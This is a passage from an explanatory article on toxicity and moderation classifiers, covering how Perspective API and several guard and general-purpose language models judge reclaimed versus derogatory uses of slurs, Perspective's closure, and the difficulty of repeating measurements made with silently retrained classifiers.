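| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 |

For the n-word, Perspective's scores were close to what annotators wanted for outsiders but far from what they wanted for Black authors. No post with the word scored below 0.40. Perspective received only the text, so it had to give a post the same score whoever wrote it. If 10% of annotators would report a post by an insider and 70% would report the same post by an outsider, the best single score is 0.4, which is 0.3 away from both. Interpreting the sentence better cannot remove that error, because the sentence is the same in both cases.

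Context could fix some of Perspective's largest errors. It gave high scores to a post that used the f-word in its British sense of "cigarette", a post that paraphrased a song lyric, and posts that quoted somebody else's abuse.

The exact differences deserve some caution, partly because the comparison treats Perspective's score as a probability that people would object, which it was not designed to be. Chance and colleagues also chose only posts that another classifier, Detoxify, had rated either very hateful or not hateful at all. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's comments, so this choice may have favoured posts that Perspective also scored very high or very low.

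In November 2026, Chance and Chang audited eight newer systems with the same posts. Four were general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat), and four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). The researchers converted each system's output into a verdict of "reclaimed" or "derogatory".

Systems built for moderation did no better as a group than general-purpose models. The systems agreed least with the annotators' majority view on the n-word, where nearly all of them did worse than chance, and most on the b-word. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. The majority judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat this rate, and only after the researchers had added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory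 use to the systems' instructions.

Adding definitions to the instructions helped some systems and harmed others. ShieldGemma improved the most, with its F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rising from 0.45 to 0.64 when its instructions allowed reclaimed language. But a program that always answered "reclaimed" would get an F1 of 0.74. ShieldGemma also became more lenient towards derogatory posts, lowering their scores by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. Llama 3.1 and WildChat got worse with the definitions. WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3 apply a fixed policy, so definitions could not be added to their instructions.

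The audit makes the systems look somewhat worse than they are, because the annotators and the systems were not given the same question. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group, while the models' basic instructions did not mention the author. When Chance and colleagues told the same annotators to make no assumption about the author, 58.5% of their answers were "derogatory". A system that agreed with those answers would often be marked wrong in the audit. The audit also used WildGuard for a task it was not designed for, since its developers meant it to check requests to chatbots.

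GPT-4o and the other general-purpose models in the audit are also well behind the best models of late 2026, which may recognise quotations, lyrics and slang better. Those newer models would still have to guess who the author is, unless the website supplies information such as earlier messages or the author's self-description. Collecting that information reduces privacy, particularly for the groups most at risk of abuse.

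The two audits provide little evidence about offensive neighbours. Every post contained a slur, so a system could flag it without a misplaced vector for an ordinary word. ShieldGemma's standard policy, for instance, names racial slurs as a violation. Testing whether context-reading models still inherit associations between identity terms and slurs would require harmless posts that contain words such as "gay" and "Mexican" but no slurs.

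### Measurement after Perspective

Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026, and will not help users move to another service. It says one reason for the closure is falling demand for a separate tool of this kind. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Researchers tested Perspective itself in 83 of them and used it as a measuring tool in many others. Sixty-one papers used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter the models' training text.

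Measurements with Perspective were hard to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models in a public comparison also changed. A lower score for "I am a gay man" in a later study could therefore reflect a new version of Perspective, and outsiders could not inspect the model to find out what had changed.

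Using one tool for both filtering and evaluation can also hide its errors. Suppose Perspective gives high scores to harmless text about gay people, and a developer removes that text before training a language model. The model will write about gay people less often or less well. If the developer uses Perspective to check the model's output, the lack of such text will look like an improvement in safety.

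To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use them to check old results and compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. But they can no longer score new sentences, for example to see how much a comment's score changes when they replace "gay" with "straight". Filtering experiments like those of Longpre and colleagues will also need a different classifier.

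The obvious replacements also have problems. Detoxify is free to download, but it was trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments and may have the same skew. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the model name that users enter. The results from guard models such as ShieldGemma depend on the wording of the policy, so researchers have to publish the exact instructions and the model version.

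For repeatable measurements, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or models that anyone can download and keep. A small static classifier like Dolma's is one such model. It may be less accurate than a model that reads context, but a saved copy will give the same scores in ten years, and anyone can look up the nearest neighbours of "gay" in its table of vectors.
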